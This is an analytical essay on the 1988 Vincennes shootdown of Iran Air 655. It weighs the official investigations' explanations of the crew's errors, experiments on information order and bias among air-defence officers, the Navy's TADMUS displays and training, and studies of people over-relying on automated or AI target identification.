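He also blamed the way Rogers had organised the crew. For the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him as his adviser. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, took over as anti-air coordinator, and the change left him acting largely as a console operator. The information coordinator thought him weak and began to lead in his place. Meanwhile the adviser had to run air defence for both the group and the ship while talking to headquarters by radio. A single wrong report could therefore reach the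 captain even if the F-14 label had biased nobody who passed it on, because the anti-air coordinator lacked the authority to check it and the adviser was too busy.

The evidence for scenario fulfilment is thin. The medical advisers inferred it afterwards from the mismatch it was meant to explain, and Crist quotes one of them as writing only that the concept "could seem as applying in this case". The timing also fits poorly, because the information coordinator had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since about 06:50, yet the heights that Rogers heard were correct until 06:53:45. If this belief distorted the coordinator's readings, it did so only after more than three minutes of accurate ones. Rising stress as the aircraft came closer could explain the delay, but then the belief would not be the only cause of the error.

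Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation. The information coordinator may have called out only distances, which his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have swapped distance and altitude when he read his display.

The details fit this explanation surprisingly well. The information coordinator remembered a height of 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and then a report at every mile, with the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate that results when somebody mistakes miles for thousands of feet, so that 11 miles becomes 11,000 feet and 10 miles becomes 10,000. Somebody could make this mistake without believing that a fighter was attacking, though that belief may explain why nobody questioned the result.

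*Time* magazine had already reported leaked findings under the headline *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. Fogarty found that the machines had not malfunctioned, but his recommendations show that he had doubts about their design. The IFF range gate had stayed on the airfield, as designed, and he asked the Navy to find a way to make it follow the selected track. He also asked it to consider putting height on the large displays and to find out why the voice circuits had degraded under heavy use. He wanted crews to practise against drones flying like airliners, with the right codes, close to simulated attackers.

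Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computer system. This implies that the crew's reports were decisive, which Crowe later denied.

### Crist: a report that nobody checked

Crist accepted the stress explanation for the information coordinator's error and agreed that Rogers had decided correctly given what he had been told. But he would not clear the air-warfare adviser. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named the adviser as Lustig.

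According to Crist, the adviser had concluded early on that the track was a hostile F-14. The adviser admitted being influenced by the holiday warning, the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, an earlier sighting of an Iranian F-14 using code 1100, the patrol plane and the gun battle. Crist faulted him for then passing on reports of a dive when a quick look at his own display would have shown the height increasing. Instead he had relied on one or two petty officers, "buttressed by his own preconceived perception of the threat". Crist believed the adviser's report of a dive "may have been pivotal". He rejected Fogarty's recommendation of no action and issued a non-punitive letter of censure.

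The charge of not checking is strong because the display was within reach and a glance takes a second or two. A single reading does not show whether an aircraft is climbing, but Rogers's group had last heard a correct height of about 11,000 feet, and the display would have shown about 12,000. That difference would have been enough to cast doubt on a dive. However, investigators could not recover what the adviser did at his console, so nobody knows whether he had the right track selected.

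It is harder to show that a preconception caused the failure. The adviser said he trusted men he had worked with, and the heights they passed on had been right until then. A busy officer with no preconception about the aircraft might have trusted them too. One sign of uneven treatment is that the adviser passed on the report of a dive as fact but is not known to have followed up when an officer called out "possible COMAIR" to him and Rogers. But Rogers had heard that call himself, so the adviser had less reason to repeat it.

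Crist also undertook to correct the guidance behind the first label, which was that "all" tracks originating in Iran were to be "unknown assumed enemy". He did so in a paragraph that appears in the less redacted text of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation but is missing from the other public copy. He gave no reason there, but the correction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the default had served the crew well.

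### Crowe: the label made no difference

Crowe considered each error and judged that none had been critical. Without the F-14 identification, he wrote, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". Rogers would have had to treat it the same way, and his crew could hardly have learned more in the time available. Crowe gave little weight to the military code, because an attacker could send a civil code or none, or to the airliner's place in the corridor, because an attacker might hide there. He called the reports of descent the most puzzling mistake but doubted that they had decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack.

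Crowe blamed conditions that Rogers could not control. The ship was fighting gunboats, and an aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight at it. The aircraft gave off no identifiable signals and did not answer warnings, and Rogers had very little time. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran.

Crowe did not consider the adviser culpable. He also argued that a letter of censure is supposed to be private and not affect an officer's career, which was impossible after so much publicity. He therefore recommended withdrawing the censure, and Carlucci agreed. Yet in the same endorsement Crowe accepted Crist's point as a lesson for the future, writing that the adviser or the anti-air coordinator should confirm important reports, such as a report that an aircraft is descending.

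Crowe's claim about the F-14 label is a counterfactual that can be partly tested against the record. By rule, every aircraft leaving Iran received the default, and Bandar Abbas had ten civil departures scheduled that Sunday alone. Yet American ships challenged only two airliners in the month before the shootdown, so the default alone did not usually lead even to a radio warning. The gun battle made 3 July different, but it would have been going on with or without the F-14 label. Crowe's claim therefore depends on how much difference the label made once the battle was under way.

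The F-14 label also figured in a decision made outside the ship. Rear Admiral Less, who approved the plan to fire, listed three considerations: the Vincennes had identified an F-14, the aircraft was inbound, and he had told the ship to warn it. Without the label, he would have been approving an attack on an aircraft of unknown type. He might still have approved it, or he might have asked what else the aircraft could be.

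Inside the ship, the track already had a label, so the "possible COMAIR" call contradicted what Crist called a "positive, authoritative identification". If the track had still been unknown, the call would have been the only specific suggestion anyone had made. Crowe said there was no time to gather more information, but the information coordinator had already queried the aircraft again right after receiving the military code, and had received only a civil one.

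Crowe's method also overlooks that the errors may have depended on one another. He asked whether removing each error alone would have changed the outcome. But if Fogarty was right about scenario fulfilment, the military code led to the F-14 label, which led to the reports of descent, so removing the label would also have prevented those reports. Crowe approved Fogarty's opinions, including this one, but still treated the errors as separate.

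Other facts suggest that Rogers could well have fired at an unknown aircraft. He held fire at 20 miles even though the aircraft had already been labelled an F-14, so the label alone was not enough to make him fire. A more dangerous aircraft than an F-14 could have come from Bandar Abbas. Iranian F-4s had attacked a tanker in February with Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles, so an unknown aircraft that might have been an F-4 should have worried Rogers at least as much as an F-14 did. He also thought his ship's close defences became less effective inside 10 miles, and he had gunboats around him as the aircraft approached that distance.

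Crowe's counterfactual is plausible, but he did not establish it. Even if it is true, a first label still influenced the outcome, because the default label was enough to lead to the shootdown. Responsibility would then shift from the men who believed the aircraft was an F-14 to the standing order that Crist set out to correct.

Crowe's advice on equipment fits poorly with his view that altitude hardly mattered. After he and Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island, he recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large displays. He also recommended finding a way to separate crucial data from the rest so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between screens.

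### The civil aviation inquiry and the psychologists

In its own inquiry, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, separated why the crew first became suspicious from why the suspicion lasted. The first suspicion came from the shared airfield, the intelligence about F-14s, the chance that Iran would send aircraft to support its boats, and the failure to match the track with a scheduled flight. It lasted because of the reported military code, the unanswered warnings, the absence of weather-radar signals, the reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and its course towards the ships.

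Apart from the timetable check, the grounds for the first suspicion were sound, and a careful crew could have shared it. The serious errors came when the crew tried to confirm that suspicion, using facts mixed with false reports about the aircraft's transponder code and its descent.

The pilot's failure to answer the warnings was also poor evidence of his intentions. Crowe called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and respond "significantly negligent". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening, because he was busy with the take-off and climb and had to talk to two control centres. Even if he was listening, only one of the warnings included his aircraft's code. Fogarty proposed a new standard warning that would give the aircraft's civil code and its position relative to a landmark. Crist rejected this because he considered the command's own revised wording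 adequate.

In October 1988 psychologists testified about the shootdown before the House Armed Services Committee. They presented it as an example of expectation shaping perception, an effect studied in laboratories for decades, and urged the Navy to pay attention to such research. The Navy later funded a programme of experiments on how its officers make decisions.

Expectation has most influence when the information is ambiguous. A console shows height as a number, and misreading 12,000 as 8,000 would be unusual. Figures spoken over a crowded circuit are much easier to mishear, especially when speakers don't always say whether they mean miles or feet. The psychologists' explanation is therefore more convincing for the errors of people who listened to the reports than for those of anyone who read a display. This also fits Fogarty's idea that listeners mistook distance for height.

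### A second aircraft under the old track number

Rogers himself offered a different explanation, that the crew had confused two aircraft. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, examined this idea in her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway 1992). She plotted the crew's recollections against the ship's recorded data, ran regressions and correlations on them, and interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the data supported him and that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought. In her view, the most significant failure was that nobody had told the two aircraft apart, because the crew lacked feedback that would have corrected the mistake. She and her adviser, Nancy Roberts, later presented the case in a defence journal article, *The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway 1995).

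The confusion could have arisen through Link 11, the radio link on which the ships shared their tracks. When the computer renumbered the airliner from 4474 to 4131, the old number became free. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester used it to share the track of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the south-east. Anyone on the Vincennes who still typed in 4474 for the airliner would have seen the strike aircraft's height and speed, so the error could have happened without any bias.

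The tapes show that a console operator did select track 4474. At 06:52 he had it on his display for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Forty seconds later the number disappeared from the ship's system. The more heavily redacted public copy of the investigation includes this selection but omits the entry about HMS Manchester. Dotterway, who used only unclassified material, may therefore have seen the trace of a second aircraft but not the entry that explains it.

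Fogarty found that no "track crossover" had occurred on Link 11, because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. His finding did not cover the reuse of 4474, so he did not refute this explanation, although he seemed to.

The speed is the best evidence for the second aircraft. The identification supervisor recalled 445 knots, which was about 60 knots too fast for the airliner but within 3 knots of track 4474's speed. However, the tapes show a different man selecting 4474, so the figure would have had to pass from him to the supervisor. The false speed also reached Crowe's first public account, which put the aircraft at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*; 445 knots is 512 miles an hour.

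The heights fit much less well. The only recorded height for 4474 is 11,900 feet. To reach 7,800 feet before its number disappeared, it would have had to drop 4,100 feet in about forty seconds, or more than 6,000 feet a minute. The timing fits even worse. The operator selected 4474 during the minute that began at 06:52, so the number was gone by about 06:53:45 at the latest, which is when the heights passed to Rogers stopped being correct. The information coordinator could not have been reading 4474 when he later reported that the aircraft was descending. The distances he gave in those reports, 11, 10 and 9 miles, were also the airliner's, and 4474 was over a hundred miles away.

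Fogarty's explanation that the figure 7,800 was a memory of the falling wreckage fits better. The table compares the crew's main errors with the three mechanical explanations.

| What the crew reported or recalled | Another aircraft's data (4474) | Distance taken for height | Falling wreckage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode II code 1100, at 06:50 | no: announced before the number was reused | no | no |
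| Descent between 25 and 20 miles | possible, but no record shows 4474 descending | no: would give 25,000 to 20,000 feet | only if the memory is misplaced |
| Descent of 1,000 feet per mile from 11 miles | no: the number was gone | yes, exactly | no: too early |
| Height of 7,800 feet | no record of 4474 at that height | roughly, at 8 miles | yes |
| Speed of 445 knots | yes, within 3 knots | no | unknown |

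No single explanation accounts for every row of the table. The wrong speed probably came from the second aircraft, which may also explain one or two early reports of descent. It cannot explain the F-14 label, because the crew had already applied it before HMS Manchester used the track number. The late reports of descent seem most likely to have come from mistaking range for altitude.

### Klein and Carlson

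In *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, cited the second aircraft as evidence against the expectancy-bias explanation. He argued that if operators called up track number 4474 and read its figures correctly, their expectations had not distorted what they read. The numbering system had led them to accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

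The argument is a useful warning because "expectancy bias" is an easy diagnosis once the outcome is known. Almost any mistake on the Vincennes that made the aircraft look dangerous could count as evidence for it. But Klein's alternative depends on track number 4474, which cannot explain the reports just before the launch. It also wouldn't rule out expectation elsewhere. The crew kept the F-14 label after a second query failed to repeat the military code, and expecting F-14s would be a natural reason to do so.

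Commander Carlson of USS Sides blamed the Vincennes's behaviour. In a 1989 letter to the magazine *Proceedings*, he wrote that Iranian forces had been plainly non-threatening in the month before the shootdown, while the Vincennes had been consistently aggressive. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports that he saw the shootdown as the climax of aggressiveness that Rogers had first shown four weeks earlier, when the cruiser came upon an Iranian frigate that had stopped a merchant ship.

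If Carlson was right, the crew's readiness to see an attack came partly from its captain, and a different first label might not have helped much. Rogers's pursuit of gunboats into Iranian waters supports this view. Other evidence counts against it. Rogers held fire at 20 miles despite his adviser's request to shoot, which Fogarty took as a sign that he understood how serious the decision was. American crews also had some reason to be wary of Iranian aircraft, since USS Halsey had warned away an Iranian F-14 the day before that Crowe called potentially threatening.

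Some later accounts say that Carlson had identified the aircraft before the launch. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the Sides identified it as non-hostile seconds before the launch. The investigation records only that Carlson judged the contact to be no threat, not that he identified it as an airliner. The Naval Institute's case study suggests that he had not. His specialists recognised the airliner's code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired, and he learned of it only minutes after the aircraft had fallen. This does not fit well with Cox's account, in which Carlson had already concluded that it was an airliner.

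Carlson had heard the F-14 label and had access to much the same intelligence, but he judged the danger differently. The comparison is inexact because his position was easier, but it shows that an officer could hear the label without concluding that the aircraft was attacking.

### Separating a reasonable suspicion from a counting error

Crowe noticed that three other men had supported the information coordinator's reports of descent, and remarked that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. A calculation shows why independence matters, using illustrative numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

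Suppose that before any evidence about the aircraft, the odds that it was a fighter were 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. That is a reasonable estimate, with F-14s flying from the airfield every day and a battle under way. Then the supervisor reports a Mode II code, which is 20 times as likely if the aircraft is a fighter as if it is an airliner, and the odds become 5 to 1. Four men then report a descent, and each report is three times as likely if the aircraft is a fighter. If the four made separate readings, the odds are multiplied by 3 four times, or by 81, and become 405 to 1. If three of them were repeating the first, there is only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 15 to 1.

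A listener who counts four reports when there is only one overstates the odds by a factor of 27. Someone can make this counting error even if their starting belief was reasonable. It may also have happened with the F-14 label. A table in the less redacted copy of the investigation lists most of the watch as having "heard" the identification and only one man as having called it.

Once the crew had accepted the code, counting the evidence correctly would probably not have saved the airliner. At odds of 15 to 1, the chance of a fighter is still about 94 per cent, and a captain who fears for his ship will probably fire. The move from 1-to-4 to 5-to-1 was a sound inference rather than a bias, but the code it relied on belonged to another aircraft.

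Omitting the second query is more serious. Suppose that a fighter that had just sent a Mode II code would fail to repeat it only one time in ten, and that an airliner would never send one. The failure to repeat should then cut the odds that the aircraft was a fighter by a factor of about ten, from 5 to 1 to 1 to 2. The table shows how these choices combine. Its last column covers the possibility that the men reported a descent because the aircraft had been labelled an F-14, and would have done so whatever it was doing, in which case their reports carry no information.

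| Evidence from IFF | Four separate reports of descent | One report, repeated | Reports produced by the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military code accepted | 405 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Code accepted, then discounted after the second query | about 40 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| No military code | about 20 to 1 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

The bottom row is close to Crowe's imagined case, in which nobody ever identifies an F-14. Here the counting error changes which aircraft the captain thinks is more likely. A captain who treats the four reports as separate puts the odds of a fighter at 20 to 1, while one who recognises that they are a single report puts them at 3 to 4 and should think an airliner slightly more likely.

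## Experiments on air-defence officers: does the first piece of evidence dominate?

In simulator experiments during the 1990s, researchers gave American officers the same facts about an aircraft in different orders. The officers had trained on Patriot or in the Navy's combat information centres. If the first fact dominates, which psychologists call a primacy effect, officers who first hear evidence that the aircraft is hostile should end up more suspicious than those who hear it last. Several of the experiments found the opposite, a recency effect, in which the latest fact counted most.

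### The belief-adjustment model

Much of this work tested a model that the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In their model, a person starts with some degree of belief in a claim and adjusts it after each piece of evidence, with each adjusted belief becoming the starting point for the next adjustment. Hogarth and Einhorn called this starting point an anchor. The term is confusing because the anchor in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment was the first number people saw, whereas this anchor changes as evidence arrives, and two or three pieces can move it a long way from the first impression.

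Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the formula as:

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (s(eₖ) − R)

Cₖ is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, after the k-th piece of evidence. s(e) is the strength of that piece as the person judges it, and R is the reference point for judging it. When someone is weighing a single claim, such as "this aircraft is hostile", R is zero and strength runs from −1 to 1. The weight w is 1 − Cₖ₋₁, the remaining distance to certainty, if the evidence supports the claim, and Cₖ₋₁, the belief held before that evidence, if it counts against the claim.

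Suppose a crew starts with a belief of 0.5 that an aircraft is hostile, then receives one hostile and one friendly cue, each of strength 0.6. If the hostile cue comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The friendly cue then subtracts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, leaving 0.32. If the friendly cue comes first, belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the hostile cue then adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, raising it to 0.68. The crew receives the same two cues either way, but ends up thinking the aircraft is probably what the later cue indicated.

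Bayes' rule gives 0.5 in both cases. A cue that moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.8 is four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is friendly, and an equally strong cue in the other direction cancels it. In the model, the friendly cue pushes the belief below 0.5 because it acts on a higher starting value. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe this as a central prediction: the larger the anchor, or current belief, the more the same contrary evidence moves it. This is nearly the reverse of what people mean when they say that a crew was anchored.

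The model retains little of the first impression. If the hostile cue has strength a and the friendly cue strength b, the final beliefs from the two orders always differ by a × b, here 0.36, whatever the crew believed at the start. Only (1 − a) × (1 − b) of the starting belief remains, here 0.16. A crew that had started at 0.9, perhaps because of a default label, would finish the hostile-then-friendly sequence at 0.38 instead of 0.32. Under Bayes' rule the two cues would cancel and the crew would still be at 0.9. A crew that followed this model would therefore give up a well-founded first label too easily.

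Recency is predicted when people take conflicting evidence one piece at a time. Two hostile cues should give the same result in either order, and someone who waits for all the evidence before adjusting once may stay close to the first item. Tubbs and Gaeth disputed part of this in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. They found that the size of the effect depended mainly on how far apart two pieces of evidence were in value, even if both pointed the same way. Recency also persisted after they trained their subjects to understand the task and assess the evidence better.

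### Patriot officers at Fort Bliss

Leonard Adelman, a decision researcher at George Mason University, and several colleagues tested the model with Army air-defence personnel. In a paper-and-pencil study published in 1993, Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick found that personnel who revised their estimates after each item of evidence showed the recency effect the model predicts. The group also used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, to give officers the same information in different sequences. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) reports that, under certain conditions, the sequence changed both how officers identified aircraft and which engagement actions they took.

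Later work at Fort Bliss, however, with officers working alone and in two-person teams, did not support recency as a general rule. Adelman reports in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* that experienced personnel interpreted the same information differently when it came in a different order. They gave more weight to the earlier evidence if they could explain away the latest cue, and to the latest cue if they could not.

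The formula can represent this as a drop in the strength of the second cue. For example, a crew that finds an innocent explanation for a hostile cue, or a sinister one for a friendly cue, might give that cue a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.6. The table shows the resulting belief that the aircraft is hostile, again starting from 0.5.

| Order of cues | After the first cue | After the second, taken at face value | After the second, mostly explained away |
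|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, then friendly | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Friendly, then hostile | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

The crew in the last column seems anchored on its first label, while the crew in the column before it seems quick to change its mind. The only difference between them is whether they had a ready explanation for the second cue.

Explaining a cue away can be good reasoning. If an aircraft has strayed from its corridor and there is a thunderstorm in the corridor, the straying means little, and the crew should ignore it whether they learn of it early or late. Explaining the cue away is an error when the crew would have given it full weight had it come first. A comparison between groups that receive the cues in different orders can reveal this error, which a single incident can't.

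Some recency is also reasonable, because an officer who gives more weight to an aircraft's latest behaviour may be tracking what the pilot intends now. An aircraft that leaves a safe corridor and then returns to it is less worrying than one that follows the corridor and then turns towards the battery, even though the two cues are the same. An experiment can therefore show that order misled officers only if its cues would mean the same in either sequence.

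### Navy officers, and students with a known right answer

Perrin, Barnett, Walrath and Grossman ran a comparable test on experienced Navy tactical officers and published it in 2001 as *Information Order and Outcome Framing*. The officers assessed unknown aircraft in an air-defence simulation, and the most recent information again had the greater influence. Trained people from two services with different equipment thus showed this recency effect.

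The cleanest design is in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996), which tested 40 undergraduates on a simulator of a ship's combat information centre that a contractor had built for the Navy. In each of 50 trials, an unknown aircraft approached, and the student checked whether it was on a commercial air route and sent a radio warning to see whether it would identify itself as a commercial flight. Half the students always checked the route first, and the other half always sent the warning first. After both checks, the student called the aircraft friendly or hostile and learned whether that was correct.

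The order carried no information, because the aircraft's route and its reply stayed the same whichever the student looked up first. The researchers also set the true odds. Aircraft on a route were friendly 80 per cent of the time, as were aircraft that answered. The chance that an aircraft was friendly was 94 per cent with both signs, 50 per cent with only one and 6 per cent with neither. These cues happen to match the worked example above, where one cue of strength 0.6 moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.8. The model therefore predicts that students with mixed evidence will put the chance of a hostile aircraft at 32 or 68 per cent, depending on the order, instead of the correct 50 per cent.

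The students did show recency. When an aircraft was off the route but claimed to be commercial, those who heard the claim last called it friendly more often than those who checked the route last. When it was on the route but silent, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. After the 50 trials, the students completed a questionnaire about an off-route aircraft that claimed to be commercial, rating it after each fact. The effect was much clearer here, and those who read the claim last rated the aircraft friendlier.

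The decisions provide weaker evidence than the ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared the two groups on eight probabilities and found one significant difference. If the eight were independent, chance would produce at least one about a third of the time, although this one was in the predicted direction. The ratings have a different weakness. Asking for a percentage after every fact makes people revise step by step, and the model predicts recency when they do, but watch officers aren't asked for percentages on duty.

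Two smaller results are relevant to real crews. The students gave the radio reply too little weight. The researchers suggested this was because a hostile pilot could lie over the radio, while the route was visible on the screen. Students who had practised with the route check first also gave more hostile ratings later, whichever order the questionnaire used. So a habitual sequence of checks may have a lasting effect, even on people who have learned most of the odds correctly.

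### Holding on to a first hypothesis

Some experts do cling to their first view. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave Army intelligence analysts a developing battlefield situation and had them choose the enemy's most likely line of advance. The analysts were generally confident whichever line they had chosen, and they tended to become more confident as more information came in. They looked for confirming evidence and gave it more weight than contrary evidence. They usually recognised contrary evidence as contrary, but they often treated it as neutral and sometimes took it for enemy deception.

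The results probably differ from those of the recency experiments because the tasks differed. The analysts had committed to a hypothesis and could look for evidence to support it. They could also dismiss any contrary evidence as deception, since an enemy planning an attack has good reason to mislead. Zhang's students could not choose which facts to look at, and they learned after every trial whether they had been wrong.

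Air-defence officers can use the same all-purpose explanation. Admiral Crowe used it to discount both the air corridor and the civil code, and an officer who discounts both has few friendly cues left that could change his mind.

On this view, the evidence about Iran Air 655 shows something like both effects. If the latest evidence simply counted most, the civil reply to the second IFF query should have sharply reduced the crew's suspicion. But the crew kept the F-14 label, and the reply was easy to explain away because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode. The reports of a descent came last, and nobody in the room is known to have offered an innocent explanation for them.

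With the illustrative numbers used above, the crew's belief would be 0.72 after they explained away the reply, and a report of descent with strength 0.6 would raise it to 0.89. A crew with no F-14 label, starting from 0.5, would reach 0.8 on the report of descent alone. This small difference supports Crowe's view that the label did not change the outcome, unless scenario fulfilment produced the reports of descent. None of the order experiments tested that possibility, because the experimenters supplied every cue and the cues were always accurate.

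### TADMUS: the Navy's programme after the Vincennes

The Navy started its programme on tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) in response to the shootdown of Iran Air 655. Its researchers first watched experienced officers use existing displays in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the errors they saw, several of which resembled those found by the Vincennes investigators. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and attached one track's history to another.

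Morrison and colleagues attributed these errors to the limits of short-term memory. They listed two other errors under bias. Some officers kept their first threat assessment throughout the scenario regardless of new information, and some judged a track by old intelligence or their experience of similar tracks. The list gives no frequencies, so it doesn't show which kind of error was more common. But it does show that trained officers can misremember a climb as a descent even when the track has no wrong label.

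The same research examined how commanders decide. In 87 per cent of the exchanges about what was going on, officers matched what they saw to something they had met before. In 12 per cent they built a story to explain the facts. They then chose a response almost entirely by recognising which standard tactic the rules of engagement called for. A first label therefore matters more than the formula suggests, because officers associate "F-14" with a pattern of expected behaviour and a prepared response.

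#### The displays

The designers wanted to present the data already in the ship's system so that its users had less to remember and calculate, without filtering the data heavily or automating the decision. One panel plotted an aircraft's height against its distance, with its past path and the reach of its weapons, so that a captain could see at a glance whether it was climbing. In the later version, every readout had an arrow showing whether altitude was rising, level or falling, much as Crowe had recommended in 1988. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, and the assumptions needed to accept it. It was meant to counter the tendency to stick with a first assessment.

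Eight expert teams tested an earlier version in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with the new displays and two without, in varied order. At set moments the researchers asked the captain and tactical action officer which tracks mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the new displays, the teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic sensor data.

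These gains are real, but they are mostly in noticing and countering danger. The displays did not change how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated with fire-control radar. Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams fired on a harmless aircraft or dropped a wrong first assessment, the outcomes most relevant to Flight 655. Defending itself sooner could help a crew against a real attacker but leave it just as likely, or more likely, to shoot down an airliner.

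The researchers also could not tell how much each panel contributed. Officers mostly used the panels for quick decisions, such as the height plot. They rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding attacks on friends and neutrals. They found it most useful when the data conflicted and they had time to read the list, whereas the Vincennes crew had plenty of conflicting data but very little time.

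#### The training

TADMUS researchers also tried to train officers to question their assessments. In the critical-thinking method that Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman developed for this training, an officer builds a story that explains the evidence, looks for conflicts and gaps in it, and judges whether there is time to keep thinking. In one exercise, the instructor tells the officer that an infallible crystal ball has shown his assessment to be wrong, and he has to explain how the evidence could still look as it does. Explaining away evidence is useful here, because an officer who is sure that a track is hostile has to find innocent explanations for the hostile cues.

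*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports a test in which such training did not lower Army officers' confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to information. Either effect could have led them to hesitate or to overreact to new reports. But unchanged confidence is desirable only if accuracy improved or was already high, because an officer who has misidentified an aircraft should become less confident.

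In 1999, Johnston, Paris and Smith reported in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that earlier experiments had found separate benefits from the training and the displays, and that they were about to test the two together. The full courses would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they cut them to two and a half hours of computer lessons on decisions, half an hour on teamwork, and two and a half hours of practice and debriefing. Eight six-person teams of officers at the Navy's surface warfare school were to receive the displays and this training, and eight other teams were to receive neither. Five more teams had used the displays alone in 1998, mainly to refine the procedure. With so few teams using only the displays, it would be hard to tell whether a difference between the main groups came from the training or the displays.

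After the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air 655, the Navy therefore treated the first identification as one problem among many. Most of the display work dealt with memory, attention and the effort of reading numbers, and most of the evidence that the work succeeded also concerns those problems.

### When a machine supplies the label

Soldiers can carry identification aids that work much like aircraft IFF, showing "friend" if a target answers a query and "unknown" if it doesn't. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied how people treat the "unknown" signal in a simulated firefight. People who were told how reliable the signal was relied on it more appropriately than people who had to work this out themselves. This is encouraging because the briefing takes only a sentence and needs no new equipment, but somebody has to know the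 true reliability, which changes with the share of friends in the area.

A display can also influence officers' decisions without identifying an aircraft. In one Navy experiment, researchers showed officers with air-warfare training snapshots of an air situation, details of one aircraft and a list of possible responses, and varied the list. The officers tended to give orders that fitted the list they saw. The list influenced highly experienced officers as much as less experienced ones.

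The largest identification experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), was a survey that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After making a first choice, many received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the researchers described the adviser's competence.

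If the pattern carries over to soldiers, a short introduction to an AI system might be worse than none, because it could move people from wariness into overreliance. But the survey compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it can't show what a course would do.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants, who were not soldiers, decided from brief glimpses whether targets were enemies or civilians and whether to fire on them from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decisions well over half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

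In both studies, the person made a judgement before receiving the machine's classification. The person's first label did not dominate, and often gave way to the machine's later one. Automation bias and recency worked in the same direction here, so the results offer little guidance about a console that displays a machine's classification before the operator has formed any view. On such a console, the first label is also the automated one, and an operator who accepts it could be anchoring, deferring to the machine, or both. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to vary both who supplies the label and when it appears.

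The order of questions may also matter. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* cites a 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Reversing the order of the questions changed the results by 15 percentage points, although the respondents received no new evidence about either man. Asking an operator for his own identification before showing him the machine's could likewise change his final answer, for better or worse.

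### From the simulator to combat

All these experiments lack the danger of a real engagement. Fear might distort a crew's estimate of the chance of attack, or it might leave the estimate unchanged but make the captain willing to fire at a lower chance of attack. An experiment that records only whether people shoot doesn't show which of these happened. Morrison and colleagues wrote that time pressure and ambiguity increased biases in their simulator, so it would be surprising if danger made crews reason more carefully.

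Half the aircraft in Zhang's task were hostile, which is also unrealistic because the share over the Gulf in 1988 was far lower. A starting estimate of 0.5 that an aircraft is hostile is therefore correct for a student doing the task but much too high for a real crew. Simulators may also teach officers the wrong starting estimate, because officers know that someone wrote the scenario and is unlikely to have made it uneventful.

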